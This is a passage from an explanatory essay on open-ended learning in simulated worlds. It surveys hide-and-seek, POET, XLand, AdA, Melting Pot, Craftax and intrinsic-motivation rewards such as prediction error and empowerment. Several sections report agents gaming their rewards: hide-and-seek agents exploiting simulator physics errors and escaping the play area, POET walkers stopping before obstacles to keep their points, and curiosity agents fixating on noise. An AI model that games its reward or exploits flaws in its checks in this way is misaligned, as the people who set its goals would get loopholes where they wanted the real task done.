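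Evolution in Chromaria stagnated when one of the four conditions did not hold. This is evidence that the missing condition matters in that world, but it does not show that all four are necessary everywhere, or that a world with all four will keep producing anything useful. In a follow-up paper, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that the results were sensitive to how strict the criterion was. They warn that designers can easily overlook this when the criterion is implicit, as in any world where creatures simply have to stay alive.

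The conditions help explain why the simplest worlds stop producing new behavior. The forager's grid fails the second condition because eating does not create new ways to eat. Geb meets that condition, since every new kind of agent changes what it takes to survive. But Geb caps the number of neurons, so no single run meets the fourth condition.

### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

Most of these worlds were small, so a lack of computing power might explain their limits. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues tested much larger ones in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Their biggest world had more than a million squares and supported over 60,000 agents at once, each with its own neural network. JaxLife, by comparison, had at most 256 agents.

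Agents receive no reward and learn nothing during their lives. Each agent's network, usually with about 22,000 adjustable numbers, turns what the agent senses into one of up to nine actions, such as moving, eating, attacking or reproducing. Every action uses energy and water. To reproduce, an agent must also collect enough biomass, the material from which agents are made. The child gets a copy of its parent's network with a small random change to each number. An agent that runs short of energy or water loses health and soon dies, and the rest die of old age. A dead agent's resources stay where it died.

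In the main experiment, the world was a beach with sea on one side. Agents that wandered inland could not find their way back to the water and died on land. Their deaths gradually moved the biomass from the sea to the land, until the sea could no longer support the population. But any agent that could walk inland, eat and return would find plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and they counted it as having evolved when the loose biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below its peak.

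They compared agents that could sense only their own condition and the square they stood on with agents that also had a compass. They ran each combination four times, for up to two million steps:

| World size | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
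| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs are few, so Bejjani and colleagues ran another 192 at two of the sizes. At any given time, mining was about six times as likely to emerge in a 512 × 512 world as in a 128 × 128 one, and populations in the larger world died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate. Letting agents sense a compass affected mining more than this increase in world size did, raising the rate at which it emerged about 35-fold.

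The paper's abstract states that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, but the evidence on mining supports a weaker claim. Agents with a compass mined in worlds of every size, though less reliably in small ones. Agents without a compass mined on the beach in only one of four runs in the largest world, and they also did so in a 256 × 256 world that started with an unusually large population. The best evidence for a size threshold comes from populations of agents with very small networks, which all died out in 256 × 256 worlds but mined consistently in 512 × 512 ones.

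The authors also tested whether a large world is equivalent to many small ones. They compared four runs at 512 × 512 with 64 runs at 128 × 128, which cover the same total area. Mining emerged in every large run, but many of the small populations failed to discover it or died out. The authors conclude that size changes the ecology, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A 512 × 512 world covers the area of 16 small ones, and a useful mutation anywhere in it can spread. If mining had a 50% chance of emerging in each small area, the chance of it emerging in none of the 16 would be only 1 in 65,536. This is a real advantage of large worlds, but it makes a simple discovery more reliable and doesn't make a more advanced one possible.

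Sight had clearer effects on foraging. In an ocean world, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them with agents that could not see beyond their own square. In the largest world, populations with sight averaged about 63,000 agents and those without it about 23,000. The agents that could see moved less and ate more. In the 128 × 128 world, the average populations were much closer, at about 1,090 and 850.

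The evidence for hunting is weaker. Sighted agents attacked rarely and made about three kills for every four attacks. Blind agents in the largest world made about one kill for every four. But in the smallest ocean world, blind agents made more kills per attack than sighted ones. A single attack can kill several agents, and blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, so the number of kills is a poor measure of skill.

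Mining is very far from general intelligence. The agents have no memory, so each action depends only on what they sense at that moment. A rule such as "walk inland while carrying plenty of water, eat any biomass, and walk back when water runs low" would be enough, and a compass makes it easy to follow. On an island, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and agents with a compass mined in all four runs there. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, they mined in two runs and died out in the other two. A desert ant solves a harder problem when it tracks a winding route and then walks straight home. The researchers also evolved a new population for each terrain, so the results do not show whether a miner from the beach could cope with a lake.

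Bejjani and colleagues suggest that ecological pressure in rich worlds may lead to increasingly intelligent agents, though they say they did not aim to produce one high-performing policy or a new optimisation method. John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that Aaron Walsman, who led the project, does not present it as a new way to engineer AI in the near term. Walsman hopes that larger worlds will produce something like the intelligence of an octopus or a bird, but he does not know whether that requires a huge world or a small, well-designed one.

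The networks in the largest run performed roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, a tiny fraction of Cotra's 10⁴¹, so researchers could try much bigger worlds. But a bigger world alone would not give these agents a memory or let their networks grow. An octopus remembers and learns during its life, so evolving anything like one would also require a different kind of agent.

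## Experiments with reward-trained agents in large task worlds

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have built shelters in simulated worlds. Simulated evolution without a reward has produced parasites, foragers and many long-lived genes, but no creature that builds a shelter. Since 2019, several laboratories have put learning agents into worlds full of objects, opponents or tasks, rewarded them for something simple, and watched for skills that were not directly rewarded.

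### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment in OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* uses a reward that depends almost entirely on who can see whom. At each step, every hider gains a point if no seeker can see any hider, and loses a point otherwise. The seekers' reward is the reverse. The only other part of the reward is a ten-point penalty for straying far outside the play area. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. The play area contains random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object, or lock it so that only their own team can unlock it, but they earn no reward for interacting with objects.

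The agents trained against copies of themselves, and six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | 110 to 130 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
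| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

The researchers had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps. But agents in this simulator can move themselves even when they are off the ground, so a seeker can climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grip it and ride it across the floor. Nobody planned this, and it would not work with a real box. Some hiders also found a way to leave the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Agents that search for any way to win will find errors in the simulator as readily as the strategies its designers intended.

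All this took 380 million games, which would take a person playing one game a minute without stopping about 720 years. The computers were much faster and reached the locked ramps in 34 hours.

The strategies also depended on choices the researchers made about the world and the training. Nobody specified a fort, but the researchers had to get many details right before the agents built one. With random walls, the agents went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of one to three agents went through four stages, and single agents facing each other went through only two. During training, the network that estimated each agent's future reward could see the whole play area, including what the walls hid from the agent. Without this, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past using ramps.

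For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with an intrinsic reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When situations were defined only by the positions of the boxes, these agents moved boxes a lot. When the definition also included rotation, speed and the other agents, they moved boxes far less. Someone therefore had to choose which details were worth exploring, which competition did not require. However, the comparison favors hide-and-seek because it measured how far agents and boxes moved, and hiders win by moving boxes.

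Retraining the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects was a better test of what they had learned. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than curiosity-trained agents and agents that started from scratch on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task, building a shelter around a post, seems similar to what hiders do, but the hide-and-seek agents learned it a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better at it.

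Agents from the chasing stage, before any tool use, learned the two building tasks about as well as agents from the later stages. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused outside it. Building a fort in hide-and-seek is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to build.

### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

In hide-and-seek the opponents supply the new problems. In POET, the algorithm that evolves obstacle courses, they come from the ground instead. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it at Uber on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a flat landscape containing gaps, stumps and rough ground. The designers' reward at each step is

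reward = 130 × distance gained − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor effort

A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. The walker passes a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one walker on level ground and then repeats four steps:

1. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET makes altered copies of that course, perhaps with wider gaps or higher stumps.
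2. It tries existing walkers on the copies and keeps only copies on which the score is between 50 and 300, so that they are neither too hard nor too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has.
3. It trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifting the network towards the versions that scored well.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

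Up to 20 courses are active at a time, and the oldest make way for new ones.

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. On three such courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle and stand there until time ran out.

Stopping makes sense under this reward. Suppose a walker has 18 points when it reaches a gap. If it stops, it keeps them. If it jumps and falls, it ends with −82, and if it clears the gap and finishes the course, it ends with perhaps 230. Jumping gives a higher average score than stopping only if the chance of success is above 100/312, or about a third. A walker early in training has a far lower chance at a wide gap, so it learns not to jump. On a course with narrow gaps, it would succeed often enough to keep practising.

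Wang and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary series of ever harder courses would be enough. They moved a walker step by step from level ground towards each target course, with the same computing budget that POET had used. This often worked for the easiest class of target, but the walkers fell well short of the harder ones. Unlike POET's walkers, they had no chance to learn on courses that were not on the way to the target.

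POET improved one walker by moving a copy of it to another course and back. The original had learned to shuffle in a crouch on level ground, which was good enough there. The copy kept tripping on a course with small stumps, and learned to stand up after several hundred rounds of training. POET then tried the upright walker on the level ground, where it replaced the croucher and eventually scored 349. The croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

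This is the clearest experimental support for the stepping-stone argument, though the comparison favours POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced a set of specialists, each paired with its own course. The experiment tested walkers on other courses that POET had made, but did not test one general walker on courses from outside the run.

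The range of possible courses was also small, since a handful of numbers described each one. *Enhanced POET* (2020) addressed this with a more flexible way of drawing terrain. It also changed the test of novelty, which had compared the shapes of courses, to compare how a set of walkers ranks on each course. A course with slightly wider gaps does not count as new if the ranking stays the same. The revised algorithm kept inventing and solving new courses after the original had begun to run out, but every walker still had the same task of reaching the other end.

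### Billions of tasks in XLand

POET varies the terrain and leaves the goal alone. XLand, DeepMind's 3D world, also varies the goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built its goals from simple statements that are either true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the yellow cube is near the black pyramid". The statements use four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. A goal joins them with "and" and "or":

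goal = (A and B) or (C and D and E)

The agent earns one point for every step at which its goal is true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Hide-and-seek needs only one statement for each player, "I see my opponent" for the seeker and "my opponent does not see me" for the hider. Goals are built from about 200 basic statements, with up to three options of three statements each, which allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

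Most randomly chosen tasks are useless for training because a beginner never scores on them or an expert always does. Before using a task, the system therefore plays it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if:

- the agent rarely gets a high score,
- the agent reliably beats the random player, and
- the random player does badly.

A separate process adjusted the thresholds for "high", "reliably" and "badly" during training. The tasks grew harder as the agents improved, with stronger opponents and more direct competition, although no rule required either. Without this task selection, an agent's 10th-percentile score across tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

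For the first two of five generations, Stooke and colleagues used a different reward to make the agents explore. An agent earned a point for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. Later generations returned to the ordinary reward, and each began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. On test tasks whose games and worlds never appeared in training, the results were:

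| | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the weakest tenth of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The scores in the lower two rows are relative to a reference mix of trained agents, so they can exceed 100 per cent. The final agent earned no reward on some tasks, most of which required it to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor. People could not do this either.

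According to DeepMind, each final agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Those steps amount to about 845 years of play at the speed of the game. At the training speed that Stooke and colleagues give, each agent would need about 46 days on eight of Google's AI chips.

The researchers also wrote 42 test tasks by hand. In one, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world without ramps, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the black and yellow cubes were both near the purple one but not near each other. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute until they stood in a suitable line, then left them alone. The agent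 could not see its reward, so it had to judge from the scene whether it had succeeded.

This behaviour may not be planning. DeepMind warns that it is hard to establish whether the agents intend it, and that it often looks accidental, though it happens consistently. Moving objects about until something works is less impressive than understanding ramps, but the habit transferred to tasks where a more specialised skill would have failed.

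The test tasks still used the same colours, shapes and four relations as the training tasks, so a new goal was like a new sentence in a language the agent already knew. The designers had also built part of the goals' structure into the agent's network, which estimates the value of each "or" option separately. But the 3.4 million training tasks were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and the agent could not have solved the rest by memorisation.

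### Learning a new task in a few tries

An XLand agent had one attempt at each test task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) gave its successor, AdA, several attempts and measured how fast it improved. They also added hidden rules to the world. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. An agent that needs the purple cube has to discover the rule by experiment, and some combinations use up the objects without producing anything useful.

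In training, AdA faced each task for one to six trials in a row. The world reset after each trial but AdA's memory did not, so what it learned in one trial could help it in the next. For example, suppose the forager with eight boxes opens one box per trial and the food is always in the same box. With a memory, it can try a new box each time until it finds the right one, so its chance of eating on trial k is k/8. On the fifth trial, that chance is 62.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent without a memory. Nobody has to program this strategy, because training on many such problems rewards networks that use their memory in this way. AdA's network did not change at test time, and everything it learned about a new task was in its memory.

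AdA's median score on 30 hand-designed tasks rose with more trials at least as steeply as that of human players. AdA also had higher absolute scores, but that comparison is less informative because the players complained of lag. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which AdA had hardly ever encountered in training. AdA solved some tasks that the players could not, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

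How well AdA adapted depended on several things at once:

- Larger networks did better, from 6 million to 265 million adjustable numbers in the main part of the network. The gain was greatest on the hardest tasks and when AdA had many trials.
- Training on 25 billion tasks worked better than training on 200 million, especially for the larger network.
- Choosing tasks near the limit of AdA's ability worked much better than choosing them at random.
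- A longer memory helped, even when the whole episode already fitted into a shorter one.

AdA's largest network did worse than one less than a tenth its size when both were trained from scratch, and did better only after first imitating a smaller trained agent. When AdA was trained on up to six trials, it stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on up to 24 trials with a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour of play.

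These trends resemble the ones that made language models improve predictably. But AdA had no human text to learn from, so a task generator had to supply the variety in its training. Bauer and colleagues found that simple terrain could limit the benefit of a larger network. Showing AdA how a person solves a task sometimes helped a great deal, but it could not make up for kinds of problems missing from its training.

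### Larger populations and unfamiliar partners

Other agents are another source of variety. In *Neural MMO* (2019), Suarez, Du and colleagues tested the effect of population size in a world modelled on online role-playing games, where agents look for food and water and can fight. The researchers rewarded agents only for living longer. They trained populations of up to 128 agents and found that agents in larger populations spread over more of the map. The agents got no reward for exploring, but staying near the starting area meant competing with more agents for the same food.

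To compare the populations fairly, the researchers put agents from each into the same world. Agents trained in larger populations outlived those from smaller ones. When groups of agents had separate networks, they settled in different parts of the map, avoiding one another. This is an autocurriculum with a simple reward, in which crowding created much of the challenge. But the contest took place in the kind of world the agents had trained in, so it measured skill at Neural MMO and not transfer to anything else.

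Agents trained together can also adapt too closely to one another. *Melting Pot* (Leibo and colleagues, 2021) tests for this with about 20 multiplayer games and more than 80 test situations. Researchers train a population on a game using that game's reward, then mix its members with unfamiliar agents whose behaviour is already fixed. The physical world stays the same, so any drop in performance is due to the unfamiliar agents. In one game, apples grow back only if some remain nearby. Agents that have learned to leave a few may do well together, then lose the whole orchard when a newcomer takes every apple it can.

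Good results with familiar partners did not predict results with strangers well. Training agents for the good of the whole group, instead of for their own scores, helped in some situations but left them open to exploitation in others. An agent's individual reward is a poor predictor of which conventions it will pick up from the others, and those conventions are useful only with agents that share them.

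XLand was a little better in this respect, because its agents trained with several generations of other players. Stooke and colleagues tested them on a version of chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Later agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate much less experienced versions. AdA's successes at teamwork are harder to interpret. Two copies of AdA did far better than one copy with a partner that moved at random, but almost any competent partner would help more than a random one.

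Varying the partners and the world separately can also miss useful combinations. MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), chooses an opponent and a level together. It selects pairs with high regret, where the agent scores far below what it could have scored. In laser tag and car racing, the opponent and the level that were hardest on average did not always make the most instructive pair. For instance, a tight bend might matter only against a rival who brakes late. Samvelyan tested the trained agents on human-designed laser-tag levels and Formula 1 tracks that were not used in training.

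### Faster worlds and learned ones

Until recently, experiments on this scale needed the resources of a large company. They were slow, in large part because the world ran on ordinary processors and the agent on graphics chips, and data had to pass between them. Newer simulators run both on the same chip. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues used this approach in *Craftax* (2024), a survival game in which agents earn reward for a fixed list of achievements, such as collecting wood, making tools and defeating monsters. In the simpler version of the game, a billion steps of training took less than an hour on a single graphics card, and a standard algorithm reached about 90 per cent of the best possible reward.

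At that speed, the 200 billion steps of an XLand agent would take a little over eight days, although a step in a flat grid world is much simpler than one in XLand. The full version of Craftax adds dungeons, magic and many more achievements. In 2024, neither curiosity rewards nor automatic curricula made much progress on it, despite the same abundance of practice. An agent can practise for a billion steps without ever coming across the sequence of actions that the next achievement requires, a separate problem that computing speed had hidden.

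*Kinetix* (2024), by many of the same researchers, used the speed to train a single agent on tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles, randomly generated from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The puzzles range from walking robots to pinball machines, but the goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching red. The trained agent could solve some puzzles designed by people on the first attempt. After further training on particular puzzles, it solved some that agents starting from scratch could not. This is better evidence of transfer than hide-and-seek provided, perhaps because the agent's skills never became tied to a single game.

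*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-programmed simulator with a network that learns from recordings of play to predict the next image. The agent trains entirely inside these predictions. Choosing imagined episodes at random would waste much of the training, so the system keeps a list of starting images and returns most often to those from which the agent did better than it had expected, a sign that it still has something to learn there. On seven video games, agents trained this way coped with levels they had never seen better than agents trained by earlier methods that learn from recordings.

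This may eventually allow developers to build agent worlds from ordinary video instead of hand-written rules. In such a world, the agent still pursues the designer's reward, which is the original game's score, because another network learns to predict that reward from the same recordings.

### Language models as teachers

All of these curricula need a way to choose the next task to practise, and most use a number, such as the agent's score or its regret. Such numbers don't distinguish useful tasks from trivial ones of the same difficulty, so researchers have begun to use language models to choose. OMNI uses a language model to pick tasks that are both learnable and interesting to people. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the model to write new worlds as code. LLM-POET adds a language model to the POET algorithm.

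In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) trained teams of agents on battles from the strategy game StarCraft. After each round of training, a model that can process video received a recording of the team's play, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommended the next battle. The model sometimes named a battle that did not exist, so a simple program replaced invalid names with the closest valid one. The recommendations took up about 1 per cent of the total training time.

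In one case the team had never won. The video showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended staying with the same battle, although the win rate alone would suggest it was too hard, and the team went on to win about 80 per cent of the time. Overall, the curricula were more effective than those from the same model without video and than methods based on numerical scores. A fairly small model, with seven billion adjustable numbers, was enough to achieve this.

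The gain comes partly from human knowledge, which changes what such an experiment can show about agent worlds. In XLand, the agent's own successes and failures determined which tasks it met. Here, a model trained on human text and video decides what counts as promising. That may well be the more practical way to train a capable agent, and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 goes further by using a language model to control the agent itself. But if the result is a broadly skilled agent, some of the credit belongs to the people whose writing and videos the model learned from. The model only chooses what the StarCraft teams train on, and their reward still comes from the game.

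### What happens when the reward changes

In a version of the hide-and-seek experiment with a different reward, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and wall them in with boxes.

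This behaviour was also a surprise and required three hiders to work together closely, but its purpose followed directly from the new reward. Hiders that earn points for staying out of sight use boxes to shut themselves in, while hiders that lose points over food use them to shut the seekers in. Neither building a fort nor trapping the seekers persisted as a goal separate from the score. Another variant rewarded hiders for eating while hidden, with food that kept reappearing in new places. The hiders built forts covering all those places when the area was small, but ignored the food when the area was somewhat larger and too difficult to cover.

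The dependence is even clearer in XLand, where a designer can change the agent's goal by replacing one statement with another. The agent may work out for itself how to build a ramp to a pyramid, but it has no reason to reach the pyramid except that the goal specifies it. An agent with a final goal of its own would have to keep pursuing something, at least for a while, after the reward for it had stopped, even though doing so lowered its score. Researchers tested how well these agents' skills carried over to new tasks, but not whether any such preference did.

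## Experiments with curiosity and self-chosen goals

Other researchers have removed the outside task and rewarded agents for learning, for reaching new situations or for gaining influence over their surroundings.

### Five intrinsic rewards

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares the main formulas. In each, s is the agent's current situation, a is its action and s′ is the next situation.

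The simplest reward is prediction error. The agent trains a network f to predict what will happen next, and its reward is the size of the mistake:

reward = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

A forager with this reward goes wherever its predictions are worst. Learning progress instead pays for improvement:

reward = prediction error before learning from the step − prediction error after it

An event that the agent can already predict earns nothing, and neither does one that it can never predict.

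Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives each possible fact θ a probability p(θ) before the observation and p′(θ) after it, then

reward = Σ p′(θ) log₂ [p′(θ) / p(θ)]

The forager has eight boxes to search, one of which holds food. If it finds the food in the first box, that box's probability rises from 1/8 to 1, and the forager gains three bits of information. If the first box is empty, the probability of each remaining box rises only from 1/8 to 1/7, and the forager gains 0.19 bits.

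State entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its time. If p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s, then

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A forager that divides its time equally among all 36 squares scores 5.17 bits. One that paces between two squares scores one bit.

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows:

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)], over all ways of choosing the action A in situation s

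The first term measures the variety of outcomes, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In the middle of a room, the forager's four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is two bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Empowerment depends on the influence the agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it.

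### The noisy television

Now put a television and a door in the forager's world. The screen turns black or white at random at every step, so any prediction is wrong half the time and the error stays at 0.5. The door follows a rule that the forager can learn, except that it jams one time in ten. The forager starts by guessing, again with an error of 0.5. Suppose its error then falls by 0.1 with every 100 tries until only the jams are left:

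| Tries at the door | Error at the door | Progress over the last 100 tries | Error at the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A forager rewarded for prediction error has no reason at first to prefer the door or the television. After 100 tries, the door gives a reward of 0.4 a step and the television gives 0.5, so the forager moves to the television and stays there, having learned a quarter of what it could about the door. A forager rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from the television. It practises on the door for 400 tries, makes no further progress in the next 100, and moves on.

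Measuring progress takes time. If the forager compares two batches of 100 predictions about the television, chance alone will make its error seem to fall by 0.1 or more nearly one time in ten. Larger batches make this mistake rarer, but they also keep the forager in front of the television longer.

Another remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. A second network learns to guess the agent's action from the situations before and after it, and the agent predicts only the features that network uses. The agent ignores random flickering because it doesn't help the network guess the action. But this may not work if the forager has a remote control that switches to a random picture. A sudden change of picture is then a good clue that the forager pressed the button, although the new picture is still unpredictable.

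The other rewards have related weaknesses. State entropy also favours a noisy screen if the picture counts as part of the situation. For information gain, the weakness depends on what the agent's beliefs are about. An agent that knows a die is fair has nothing more to learn about the die itself, but Belikov points out that each throw still provides about 1.8 nats of information about how it landed. An agent rewarded for this information could throw dice forever.

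Static offers no empowerment because the agent cannot influence it, but a dial can offer a lot. If the forager can turn a dial to any of 16 settings in one step, its empowerment there is four bits, twice as much as in the middle of a room. Belikov calls the resulting behavior "camping on a toy".

Empowerment can also miss control that depends on several actions together. Suppose the forager chooses whether to press a button on each of two steps, and a lamp lights only if the two choices differ. Together, the choices control the lamp completely. But if the forager makes each choice at random, neither one alone gives any information about the lamp, so empowerment measured one action at a time is zero.

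### Curiosity as the only reward

The best-known test of curiosity alone is *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents in 54 environments with the prediction-error reward from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), and used the games' own scores only to evaluate them. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two physics simulations and two mazes.

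Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that training programs usually give an agent when a game ends, because an agent can score highly in the Atari game Breakout just by trying to make the game last. They treated death as an ordinary event that sends the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict it well.

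Curiosity worked surprisingly well in many games. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., the agent got through several levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other had no reason to win, and they learned to play extremely long rallies.

The agents' performance depended heavily on what they had to predict. Agents that predicted features from a network trained to guess actions scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The figure was 70 per cent for agents that predicted features from a fixed, untrained network. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their errors.

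Beating random play is a low standard, and in some games curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues give Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of games where the score had little to do with exploration or the agent explored inefficiently. They suggest that following curiosity often raises the score because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the agents seemed purposeful partly because of how the games were designed, and a world that doesn't lead agents this way would be a harder test.

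The method can fail when an agent is able to produce randomness, because the agent can keep rewarding itself without making progress. When Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in the mazes, learning slowed drastically, though some long runs still succeeded.

### Practising where progress is fastest

The curious agents in these games earned rewards step by step and never set themselves a target. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group at Inria, a French research institute, has developed algorithms that do. A typical one repeats four steps:

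1. The agent samples a goal, usually from a kind of goal on which its success rate has been changing fastest.
2. It tries to reach the goal with the best behaviour it knows, plus some random variation.
3. It records what actually happened, so a failed attempt at one goal can still teach it how to reach another.
4. It updates its estimate of progress on that kind of goal.

With N kinds of goal, one version of the rule chooses kind i with probability

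pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σ |LPⱼ|

LPᵢ is the recent change in the success rate on that kind of goal, and ε is a small share of practice that the agent spreads evenly. Suppose a forager has four kinds of goal and ε is 0.2:

| Kind of goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a square | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Pushing a block | 30% | 50% | 69% |
| Carrying food | 60% | 65% | 21% |
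| Moving a block that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The formula uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so the agent also returns to a skill it has begun to forget. In 2019, Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a simulated robot arm. The arm coped well with impossible goals and practised old skills again when its performance on them dropped.

An earlier experiment shows how learning progress can set the order of an agent's interests. In 2007, Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot could drive around and emit a sound, choosing a pitch between 0 and 1, and it tried to predict how far away the toy would be at the next step. Pitches up to 0.33 made the toy move at random, pitches from 0.34 to 0.66 made it stop, and higher pitches made it jump to the robot.

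The robot first concentrated on the high pitches, where the distance was always zero and therefore easy to predict. It then turned to the middle ones, where it had to learn how its own driving changed the distance. It largely avoided the low pitches, where the distance was unpredictable, like the picture on a noisy television. The researchers did not program this order, but they did decide that the robot should predict its distance from the toy.

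Choosing goals can be a faster way to learn than trying random movements, especially for an agent with a complicated body. An arm with 15 joints that each have ten positions has 10¹⁵ possible postures. Its hand may be able to reach only 10,000 distinguishable places, because many postures put it in the same spot. An agent that picks a place for the hand and learns one way to get there can ignore most of the other postures. Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer found in 2013 that exploring this way could be much faster than exploring joint movements.

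The method becomes harder to use as the number of possible goals grows. An agent cannot test itself regularly on billions of goals, so it has to group them, and a poor grouping hides progress. If the forager puts one learnable goal in a group with 99 impossible ones, learning that goal perfectly raises the group's success rate by only one percentage point.

Curiosity can also help agents learn things that people have chosen for them. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reports that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a virtual robot curiosity and that it learned language twice as fast. As it learned, the robot took playful detours and made grammatical mistakes like a toddler's. Its curiosity was a means of learning language, a goal that a person had chosen for it.

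### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

If intrinsic rewards resemble whatever drives human exploration, agents trained on them should explore roughly as people do. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax is based. Some discoveries in the game depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

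The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. Nobody had seen the game before. The participants learned how the controller worked but received no goal and saw no score, and they could play for up to 20 minutes. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300. The agents trained for a million steps each, about 370 times as many as an average adult took. There were 13 agents for each of three rewards:

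- The APT agents earned a reward based on state entropy.
- The NovelD agents earned a reward based on information gain.
- The control agents earned an extrinsic reward for achievements in the game, such as making a tool.

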